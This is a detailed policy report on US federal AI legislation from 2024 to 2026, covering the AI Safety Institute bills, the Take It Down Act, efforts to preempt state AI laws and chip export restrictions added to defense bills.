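The main obstacle in the Senate was Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee. He considered the committee's AI bills regulatory overreach and said he would oppose them unless senators amended them before they reached the floor, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2024). Schumer had little floor time to overcome an objection.

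The November election then gave Republicans a reason to wait. They were about to control the White House and both chambers, and Trump had promised to revoke Biden's order. A deal in December would have written parts of that order into law a few weeks before he took office.

### Putting the AI Safety Institute in statute

The Future of AI Innovation Act would have made it harder for a later administration to close the AI Safety Institute. Its sponsors were Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. The institute would have written voluntary standards and run a program where companies could have their models tested. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill that week, according to Transformer's *Senate Commerce Committee advances*.

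Cruz treated the bill as a way to protect Biden's order. MeriTalk reported that he complained it "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute" and lost votes on several amendments meant to weaken the order. Other amendments passed, according to Transformer. One would have required the president to forbid agencies from issuing guidance saying, for example, that AI should be "designed in an equitable way". The bill that left the committee therefore combined support for the institute with an attack on other parts of Biden's AI policy, so Democrats would have found it awkward to pass unchanged.

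In September 2024, the House Science Committee approved its own bill, which would have called the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The bill was one of the nine AI measures covered in Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. The committee also approved House versions of the CREATE AI Act and the NSF AI Education Act that day. The CREATE AI Act had 66 cosponsors from both parties (DLA Piper, 2024). Both bills won committee approval in both chambers, but neither became law.

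Cantwell and Young tried again on February 26, 2026, with Republican Marsha Blackburn and Democrat John Hickenlooper, according to the U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Their new bill, S. 3952, would authorize the renamed center and set up testing facilities with the national laboratories. The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*, still uses the words "NIST AI Safety Institute" in a heading. It also credits the senators' FUTURE of AI Act of 2017 with creating the National AI Advisory Committee. That bill proposed the committee but did not pass, and the National AI Initiative Act created it three years later. Some provisions of the 2026 bill come from the committee's recommendations.

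In the House, Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) has moved further. The Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which keeps the initials. It would also bar the center from making or enforcing rules, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. The 2024 Senate bill also relied on voluntary standards, so the ban probably mattered less to Republicans than the change of president, since by 2026 their own administration had renamed the office and kept it.

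Members disagreed mainly about money. The bill authorizes $20 million a year through fiscal 2032, twice the maximum that Congress allowed the center for fiscal 2026. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew his amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center would need. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the limit on how many technical experts the center could hire. According to the House Science Committee's record of the amendments, members also assigned the center to assess trends in AI systems that carry out AI research on their own.

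Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also included the center in a broader draft bill that would override many state AI laws. The center could become law as part of that bill, but this would tie a proposal that passed committee unanimously to the most contested question in AI legislation, whether to override state laws.

### The Take It Down Act

Cruz and Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. Cruz often spoke of a Texas student whose classmate had used AI to make fake nude pictures of her when she was 14. Snapchat had left the pictures up for months and removed them only after Cruz's office called.

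The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people, whether real or AI fakes, without their consent, or to threaten to do so. The maximum sentence for publishing is two years in prison when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a minor. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the platform rules.

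The Senate passed the Take It Down Act by unanimous consent on December 3, 2024. With a month of the term left, congressional leaders added its text to a stopgap spending bill, which they released on December 17. The spending bill was 1,547 pages long and included many unrelated measures. Musk attacked it the next day, mostly for its length and cost, and Trump soon joined him. House Republican leaders withdrew it, and Congress passed a 118-page version that kept the government open but left out the Take It Down Act. No one had campaigned against the act itself, but the House did not take up the Senate's separate bill before the term ended.

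Cruz, who by then chaired the Commerce Committee, reintroduced it with Klobuchar in January 2025 as S. 146. The Senate passed it again by unanimous consent on February 13, and the House passed it 409 to 2 on April 28. Trump signed it on May 19. The criminal provisions applied immediately, while platforms had a year to set up a process for removal requests. Sponsors had introduced the proposal four times in about seven months, including the House companions, so counting by bill number would give one success and three failures.

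The act had several advantages over the broader bills. Its sponsor, Cruz, had been the senator most willing to block AI bills in 2024, and in 2025 he decided what his committee took up. Melania Trump also campaigned for the bill at the Capitol in March 2025, and the president endorsed it in a speech to Congress the next day.

It also helped that the bill dealt with one harm that voters could easily understand, and that most states already had laws against sharing such images. The bill needed no new agency or research budget, and it did not require Congress to decide how to regulate AI models. Large platforms, including Meta, Google and Snap, supported it even though it gave them a new duty. Civil liberties groups warned that the 48-hour deadline would push platforms to delete lawful material without checking it, but they persuaded very few members to vote no.

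The bill had all these advantages at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. The closest comparison is the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in July 2024 and again in January 2026, but as of June 2026 the House had not. Its lead sponsors, Senator Richard Durbin and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, are Democrats, and the White House has not run a comparable campaign for it. Both bills had a subject sympathetic enough to get them through the Senate, but only the one the president actively supported has become law.

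## 2025-2026: the repeated attempt to override state AI laws

Republicans tried three times in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, through a budget bill, the annual defense bill and an executive order. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from the budget bill, and congressional leaders left it out of the final defense bill. President Trump's executive order is in force, but it cannot cancel a state law, and Congress had not passed a statute to do so by late November 2026.

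Preemption is the overriding of state law by federal law on the same matter. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can preempt state AI laws by passing a statute. The table lists the proposal's versions in order, with the later ones graded against the ban that the House passed in May 2025.

| Date | Vehicle | Duration | Scope | Exceptions | Outcome | Grade of afterlife |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
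| May 2025 | House reconciliation bill | 10 years | State laws regulating AI or automated decisions | General laws; criminal penalties | Passed the House 215–214 | Starting point |
| Early June 2025 | Senate reconciliation bill | 10 years | Similar laws, in states that took new broadband money | States could decline the money | Replaced by a compromise | Substance, in states that accepted |
| Late June 2025 | Blackburn-Cruz compromise | 5 years | The same condition | Children's online safety; images and likeness | Collapsed; Senate struck the provision 99–1 | Substance, narrower |
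| November–December 2025 | Fiscal 2026 NDAA | Not settled | A national standard in place of state laws | Not settled | Left out | Idea |
| December 11, 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Until revoked | State AI laws that officials consider onerous | Child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI, but only in the proposal to Congress | In force, partly carried out | Idea; some substance if agencies add grant conditions |
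| March 20, 2026 | White House recommendation | No end date | "Undue burdens" and all state regulation of AI development | General laws, zoning, states' own use of AI | Not enacted | Idea |
| June–November 2026 | Obernolte-Trahan bills | 3 years in the June draft | State laws on AI development | Rules for users of AI, minors, state purchasing | Pending | Substance, narrower |

### A ten-year ban in the budget bill

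In May 2025 House Republicans were assembling a reconciliation bill to enact much of Trump's tax and spending agenda. The Energy and Commerce Committee released its part on a Sunday night and began the markup two days later. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025). Automated decision systems include software that scores job applicants or loan requests, so the ban would have covered much more than chatbots.

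Before the floor vote, Republicans changed the text to cover AI "entered into interstate commerce" and to exempt state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The first change probably made little difference, since most commercial software crosses state lines.

The ban also spared general laws that treat AI like comparable systems. A state could still have prosecuted fraud committed with a chatbot, but it could not have enforced a rule requiring bias tests only for AI hiring tools. Many laws fall between those two examples, and the law firm Goodwin wrote in *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025) that it expected litigation over them.

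The House passed the whole package on May 22 by 215 votes to 214 (Route Fifty, *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium*, 2025). Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said in June that she had not known about the AI section and would have voted no if she had, which would have defeated the bill.

### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

The ban next had to get past the Senate's Byrd rule. *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* reproduces the House text, which placed the ban in a section giving the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems. Only the money had a budget effect.

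Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee published a different version on June 5. It added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 to extend fast internet service, and linked that money to a ten-year pause on state AI rules, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The Senate parliamentarian allowed the provision to stay in the bill.

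The Senate rewrite let states keep enforcing their AI laws if they gave up the money, whereas the House text barred enforcement outright. Splitting the $500 million evenly among the 56 states and territories in the program would give each about $9 million, which California could easily do without.

The existing program was worth $42.45 billion, about 85 times as much as the new money. Some Republicans objected that the pause put these popular grants at risk, according to Axios (2025). A condition on the new money alone would have put little pressure on large states, but any threat to the existing grants lost Cruz votes from senators whose states were counting on them.

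### The 99–1 vote

Opposition came from both parties. Legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the pause, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had a particular interest because her state has a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

Blackburn and Cruz agreed over the last weekend of June on a compromise that cut the pause to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses. Andrews reported for IAPP that the compromise was gaining support until Blackburn backed out during the Senate's long session of amendment votes. Blackburn said that Congress should not block the states before passing its own protections for children and privacy online.

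Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in offering an amendment to remove the provision. The Senate adopted the amendment early on July 1, 2025. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it.

The margin exaggerates how many senators opposed any limit on state AI laws. Even Cruz voted to remove his own provision. Once the compromise had failed, its supporters had little to gain from defending it in a vote they were sure to lose. Senators might have split much more evenly had they voted on the five-year version a day earlier.

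### One national market or fifty state laws

The moratorium was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Supporters want a single national market. They argue that different rules in every state are costly to follow, especially for start-ups, and that one state's law can govern companies elsewhere. Trump has also argued that letting states add their own rules is too risky while the United States competes with China for AI superiority, according to Fortune (2026).

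Opponents replied that the 2025 versions would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. After the vote, Cantwell said that "we can't just run over good state consumer protection laws" (Senate Commerce Committee announcement, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Republican opponents argued that the pause would endanger jobs, infringe on states' rights and let deepfakes spread, according to The Markup (2025).

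The two sides also disagreed about how many state rules there were. Winters and Weiland (2025) counted 1,065 AI bills active in state legislatures in 2025. Their report, *Debunking The Deregulators*, was published by the Consumer Federation of America, which opposed the moratorium. By August, governors had signed 219 of the bills, or 21 percent. States that Trump won in 2024 accounted for 42 percent of the bills but 136 of the 219 laws, or 62 percent. A stricter list of bills that would regulate private companies in general contained 56, six of which had passed.

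Six laws are much less of a patchwork than one might expect from a thousand bills. But even one large state's law could affect products nationwide, because a company that sells the same model everywhere may redesign it to satisfy that state. Adam Thierer, a critic of state regulation whom Winters and Weiland quote, worried about this kind of influence from California and New York.

States also pass a much larger share of their AI bills than Congress does. In the 117th Congress, 2.6 percent of the bills Harris's search returned became law, compared with 21 percent in the states. Both counts are broad and include many minor measures. State legislatures may therefore keep adding laws while federal proposals to override them stall, which would give companies more reason to keep asking for preemption.

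### The defense bill

House Majority Leader Steve Scalise revived the idea in November 2025, when he said that Republican leaders were considering adding it to the fiscal 2026 NDAA, the annual defense bill. On November 18, Trump called for a single federal standard and urged Congress to put it in the defense bill or pass it separately.

The Byrd rule did not apply to the defense bill, but this time Republicans needed Democratic votes in the Senate. The negotiators would also normally consult committee leaders, including Cantwell, who had just helped remove the moratorium.

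Several Republicans objected too, including Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. On December 2 Scalise said the defense bill was not the best place for the proposal and leaders would look for another. The agreed text of the bill, released less than a week later, did not include the proposal.

### The order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, the day after the House approved the defense bill. A draft of the order had already leaked on November 19, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Draft Executive Order Would Tie Non-Deployment Funding to State AI Regulation* (2025), during the negotiations over the defense bill.

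The text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives most of the work to four agencies. The next table compares their deadlines with what they had done as of the latest available reports.

| Instruction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | January 10, 2026 | Formed January 9 |
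| Commerce Department: publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Not published by April 24 |
| Commerce Department: make states on that list ineligible for part of the broadband money | March 11, 2026 | No notice by September 29 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Draft statement issued for comment July 1 |
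| Federal Communications Commission: consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | Still waiting for the list on April 24 |
| White House advisers: propose legislation | None | Published March 20 |

The Justice Department was the only agency to meet its deadline, with a one-page memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that three steps due on March 11 were still missing six weeks later. It also reported that the White House was calling legislators in Republican states about AI bills it disliked, a way to apply pressure without a statute or formal proceeding.

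The part about grants is the closest to the failed moratorium. Trump told every agency to consider giving discretionary grants only to states without conflicting AI laws. A state that already had such a law could sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while it received the money. This would have much the same effect as the Senate's pause, except that agencies would decide which grants and which state laws were affected.

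### What the order cannot do without Congress

Bullock (2025), of the legal think tank LawAI, explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the order does not and could not preempt any state law. Trump can tell federal officials to sue states or withhold certain grant money, but judges decide whether a state law stands, and Congress sets the terms of the grants.

The order suggests two main grounds for lawsuits. One is the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that limits state laws affecting interstate trade even where Congress has not acted. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that such laws are generally valid unless they deliberately favor in-state businesses, which the best-known state AI laws do not do.

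Advocates of preemption prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which allows a challenge to a state law if its burden on trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. To strike down a state AI safety law under *Pike*, a judge would have to decide that its safety benefits were too small, and Bullock doubts that judges would overrule a legislature on that question. The other ground for a challenge is conflict with existing federal regulations, but few of those cover AI.

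Bullock expects the funding provisions to influence states more than the lawsuits will. The threat applies to the broadband money left for purposes other than building networks, estimated at more than $21 billion. Conservative states with small budgets and large rural populations need this money more than California or New York does, so the threat would put the most pressure on states run by the president's own party.

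It is also open to legal challenge. Congress wrote the broadband program's rules in 2021 without mentioning AI. According to Lawfare, the administration's implicit theory is that officials may consider a state's AI policy when judging whether its spending plan is in the public interest. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) told the program's administrator in March that Congress had deliberately left states free to choose among many uses for the money.

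So far the administration has not tested the theory. The Commerce Department repeatedly missed its own deadlines for issuing general guidance on the money, and senators from both parties complained in September, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026). States without AI laws were also waiting for their share, so the delay gave no state a reason to repeal its AI law.

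In the order, Trump told advisers not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. Bullock points out that these exceptions apply only to the legislative proposal, so the task force can still sue over a child safety law. The leaked draft criticized California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety protocols. The final order left out that criticism, so Bullock lowered the estimated chance of federal action against the law from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

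### Colorado and Minnesota

The order directly criticized only one state law, Colorado's 2024 AI Act. The act aimed to prevent discrimination and required companies to disclose information about AI used in sensitive decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to challenge the act in April 2026. The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

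One of the department's main arguments was not on the order's list. The act exempted systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. As the law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains, the department argued that this exemption authorized unequal treatment without the justification the Constitution requires. That argument would not work against a law like SB 53, which has nothing to do with discrimination.

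The legislature acted before any court decided the case on its merits. Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI while a request to block it was pending, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the new law removed many of the safety and testing requirements.

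The lawsuits may have hurried the legislature, but they do not fully explain the change. Polis expressed reservations when he signed the original act in 2024, and legislators had postponed it once in 2025, before Trump issued his order.

Minnesota banned AI "nudification" tools, which generate realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that the ban violated free speech. Minnesota defended the law in court, and the Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

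On September 4, a federal judge refused to block the ban, and xAI appealed the same day. The judge relied mainly on the company's delay and its failure to show irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, so the ruling is weak evidence of whether such bans are constitutional. It also leaves the order's two main theories untested, because xAI based its claim on the First Amendment.

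The FTC's proposed statement makes the federal preemption argument more directly. Under it, federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's original act wherever the two conflict, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had replaced that act seven weeks before the commission asked for comments. EPIC objects that the agency has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets a statute, and a court can interpret the statute differently.

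### The White House recommendation and the bills of 2026

The White House sent Congress its legislative recommendation in March 2026. The four-page *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". It would also stop states from regulating AI development at all, from penalizing developers for other people's illegal use of their models, and from unduly burdening the use of AI for activities that would be legal without it.

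States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their zoning powers, and control over how their own agencies use AI. These exceptions are broader than the ones Trump listed in December.

The recommendation partly addresses the complaint that the moratorium offered nothing in place of state law. It calls for federal duties on AI platforms likely to attract minors, including age checks and features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. For the most capable models, it calls only for national security agencies to understand what the models can do and plan for any concerns. It also opposes creating a new federal body to regulate AI. States would therefore lose their authority over model safety, with no new federal duty on developers to replace it.

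The White House did not attach the recommendation to any bill, as Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) noted. Two days earlier, Blackburn had released her own draft bill, the Trump America AI Act. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the draft mostly reflected the same priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability. It would also repeal Section 230, which shields online platforms from many lawsuits over users' posts. Blackburn's opposition in 2025 therefore did not mean she rejected a national AI law.

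Cantwell also left room for a deal, telling Lawfare that the White House framework "identifies key areas to address". In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft in June that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). By November, Trahan wanted stricter state laws to remain in force.

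The November elections make that approach more likely to shape the next attempt. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Trump can still veto a bill that leaves too many state laws in place, so a preemption statute would probably need terms that both he and the Democratic leaders accept.

### Counting a proposal that keeps returning

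A tally by bill number misses most of this history. The 2025 moratorium was a section of the reconciliation bill, which became law without it, so a tracker of whole bills records the bill's passage but not the moratorium's failure. The attempt to use the defense bill is even harder to find because it never reached a vote. Text matching against enacted laws would miss both attempts, since no law contains the provision.

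The Senate's 99–1 vote was also a poor guide to what the executive branch would do. Trump signed the order less than six months after the vote, and by January, a month later, the Justice Department had a task force working toward the same goal. The vote was a better guide to Congress, which had not overridden state AI laws through November 2026.

A forecast question about preemption therefore has to specify whether it counts a federal statute, a federal action against a state law, or a state's decision to weaken its own law. By the end of May 2026, Congress had not enacted a preemption statute, but the federal government had acted against a state law and a state had weakened its own.

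## 2025-2026: chip export bills and other AI riders on the defense bill

Members of Congress have tried to limit sales of American AI chips to China through two successive defense bills (NDAAs). Negotiators dropped the first attempt, the GAIN AI Act, in December 2025 after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. A year later, according to press reports, congressional leaders agreed to put three stricter bills into the fiscal 2027 NDAA. They had not released the text by December 4, 2026.

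The three bills are the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. They would restrict companies that sell chips or chipmaking machines. None would require an AI developer to test a model, so their passage would not mean Congress had enacted an AI safety law.

### The GAIN AI Act

Nvidia designs most of the specialized chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and AMD is its main American rival. Both need a Commerce Department license to sell their most powerful chips to China. The GAIN AI Act would have required them to serve American customers before buyers in China or any other country under a US arms embargo, according to TTNews' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*.

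The effect on exports would have depended on chip supply. In a shortage, American orders could have taken every available chip and left none for Chinese buyers, but with enough chips Nvidia could have served both. The bill's supporters presented it as an "America first" measure, which Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) describes as a way to appeal to the Trump administration.

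The House passed its fiscal 2026 defense bill in September 2025 without a chip rule, according to the news site Parameter. The Senate's version, which passed 77 to 20 in October, included the GAIN AI Act. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the Senate vote and warned that Nvidia was developing a chip for China, the B30A, that was more powerful than the H20. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay under earlier export limits.

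Technology companies split over the bill. Microsoft and Amazon supported it because they buy huge numbers of chips and it would have given them priority over their Chinese rivals. Nvidia replied that it would never deprive American customers of chips, so the rule was unnecessary and would only hurt competition abroad. White House officials sided with Nvidia and by November 20 were urging members to reject the measure. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, argued that the United States gains more if Chinese developers depend on American chips than if export limits push them toward Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

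On December 3 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and members of Congress in Washington. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported the same day that negotiators had left the measure out. Tom's Hardware doubted that the omission would have much effect in the short term, because China was keeping its own companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

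Trump loosened the existing limits the following week, as the House approved the final defense act. His administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China and give the government 25 percent of the proceeds, according to Chief Investment Officer's *US House Passes $900B Defense Bill, Tightening Controls on Investments Into China*. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

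Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on December 19, 2025, the day after Trump signed the defense act. Mast chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees export controls. The bill would let Congress review chip sales as it reviews arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025).

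Mast's committee approved it 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) gives the fullest account of that version, which sorts chips into two groups. The Commerce Department could license sales of chips like the H200 to China, Russia, Iran and other listed countries, but only after a review by Congress. The department would have to refuse every license for more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

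For an H200 sale, the review would work like this:

1. Nvidia applies for a license to sell to a Chinese company.
2. If the Commerce Department intends to approve the sale, it notifies the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees at least 30 days ahead, or 60 days ahead during the summer recess.
3. Members who object introduce a joint resolution to block the sale, which both chambers must pass.
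4. The president can veto the resolution, and Congress can then try to override the veto.

Congress would rarely manage to block a chip export this way. Under the arms sales law that Mast copied, members have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval since 1976, and none has stopped a sale. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 percent on a resolution's chance of success.

That figure understates Congress's influence over arms sales, because Congress exerts most of it earlier. The State Department tells the committees in confidence about a planned sale, and it usually waits if a senior member objects. Khawam doubts that a similar custom would develop for chips under an administration that opposes the review altogether.

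The outright ban would have a more certain effect because it has no emergency exception and closes the gap that Nvidia used when it designed the H20. It would cover any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 that reached the lower group's processing thresholds, so Nvidia could not avoid the ban by designing a new chip just below the upper limit.

In the version Khawam describes, this ban has no end date, although press reports such as Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) call it a two-year ban. For two years, the Commerce Department may not change the technical thresholds. After that it could loosen them, but only with the approval of other agencies, after consulting Congress, and after finding that the change would not harm national security.

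The bill would also cancel existing licenses for covered chips. In January the Commerce Department had begun to consider H200 sales to China case by case, capping sales of each chip at half its US sales. Khawam calculates that this cap would let China buy nearly 900,000 such chips, about twice as many as Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026.

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a Senate version, S. 4456, on April 30, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. S. 4456 has the same full name as Mast's bill, H.R. 6875, and opens with the same license requirement.

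The link to the GAIN AI Act is looser. LegiPlex's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, lists the GAIN AI Act among the earlier filings of S. 4456, as if the two were one proposal. But they work quite differently, since the GAIN AI Act was a rule about who gets chips first and S. 4456 relies on a ban and a review by Congress. Only the aim of keeping advanced chips from China carried over. The new bill is closer to the SAFE Act, a bill members were preparing in December 2025 that would write the existing limits on chip sales into law.

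### Tracking chips and restricting chipmaking machines

Even with a ban on direct sales, Chinese companies can get computing power by buying smuggled chips, making their own, or renting chips in another country. The other bills deal with these routes.

To curb smuggling, the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips shipped abroad, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg. Huang acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

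The MATCH Act covers the machines that chip factories use. American companies already face limits on selling this equipment to China, but Chinese factories also need machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. The bill would give the Dutch and Japanese governments 150 days to match American export controls, and it would restrict both sales and repairs. An earlier draft would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened this to a requirement for US permission. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

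A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centers. Faisal reports that the agreed version of the AI OVERWATCH Act now also covers these rentals, in language that Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, supported. If so, the substance of the fourth bill would become law as part of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which was included in the defense act.

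### Into the Senate's defense bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 defense bill 18 to 9 in June 2026. In mid-July, the senators managing the bill added the three chip measures to their manager's amendment, a package of changes they prepare for the floor. A news item reposted in *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) called this a sign of broad support among Senate leaders. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had by then approved its own versions of all three bills, but the House defense bill had no equivalent measures.

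The amendment shortened the ban on Blackwell chips from two years to 18 months. If the ban started in December 2026, it would end in June 2028, about seven months before Trump's term does. A two-year ban would have lasted until the final weeks of his term.

The full Senate never adopted the chip measures. Democrats blocked debate on the defense bill on July 14 over the war in Iran and the bill's cost. The full Senate still had not passed its version by October 15, so *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), published that day, compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's text.

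The House had passed its bill on July 22, by 219 to 206 according to MeriTalk, which names the members who crossed party lines. The Congressional Research Service gives the vote as 216 to 212, which may be the count from an earlier vote on the terms of debate.

Opponents had several months to get the measures removed. China's government denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By late September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to weaken or remove them, according to Mills (2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). The same approach had worked for Nvidia the year before.

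### November and December 2026

In November a scandal weakened Nvidia's position in Washington. Huang resigned after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China get restricted chips. Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned.

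House Speaker Mike Johnson said on November 12 that he favored limiting China's access to advanced chips and saw "a developing consensus in Congress" (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). Four days later the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public comments on it. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. A later administration could withdraw it without Congress's approval.

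Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bills needed. The Senate had sent the AI OVERWATCH Act to his committee in April. Scott signaled support for the chip bills for the first time on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill and planned to release the whole bill within days.

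| Part of the AI OVERWATCH Act | House committee, January 2026 | Reported agreement, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on Blackwell-class chips | At least two years | At least 18 months |
| Review of other advanced chips | 30 days | 30 days |
| Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Not covered in Khawam's account | Covered |

The right-hand column is based on press reports because the leaders have not yet published the text. Similar reports about the GAIN AI Act in 2025 were correct, but negotiators can still change a definition or an exception in these bills at the last moment, and that could determine which chips Nvidia may sell.

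Trump's position is less clear. As of July, the administration had not taken a public position on the three bills, though in January Sacks had agreed with a post that called the AI OVERWATCH Act an assault on presidential authority. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects Trump to sign the defense bill whatever it contains, because Trump wants more military spending and money for the war in Iran (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). West is probably right, although Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 defense act.

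Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, estimated up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass. That seems low if every leader whose consent was needed has now agreed, but he may have made the estimate before Scott's approval became known.

Nvidia also has less to lose than it did a year ago. It has stopped selling H200s under license and told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. At the December 3 hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the GAIN AI Act and that Huang now claimed to support such limits.

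### Other AI provisions and their survival

The fiscal 2026 act does restrict American investment in Chinese technology companies, including those that develop AI. The Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Celebrates Key Banking Committee National Security Wins* (2025) credits Senator John Cornyn's FIGHT China Act for these restrictions.

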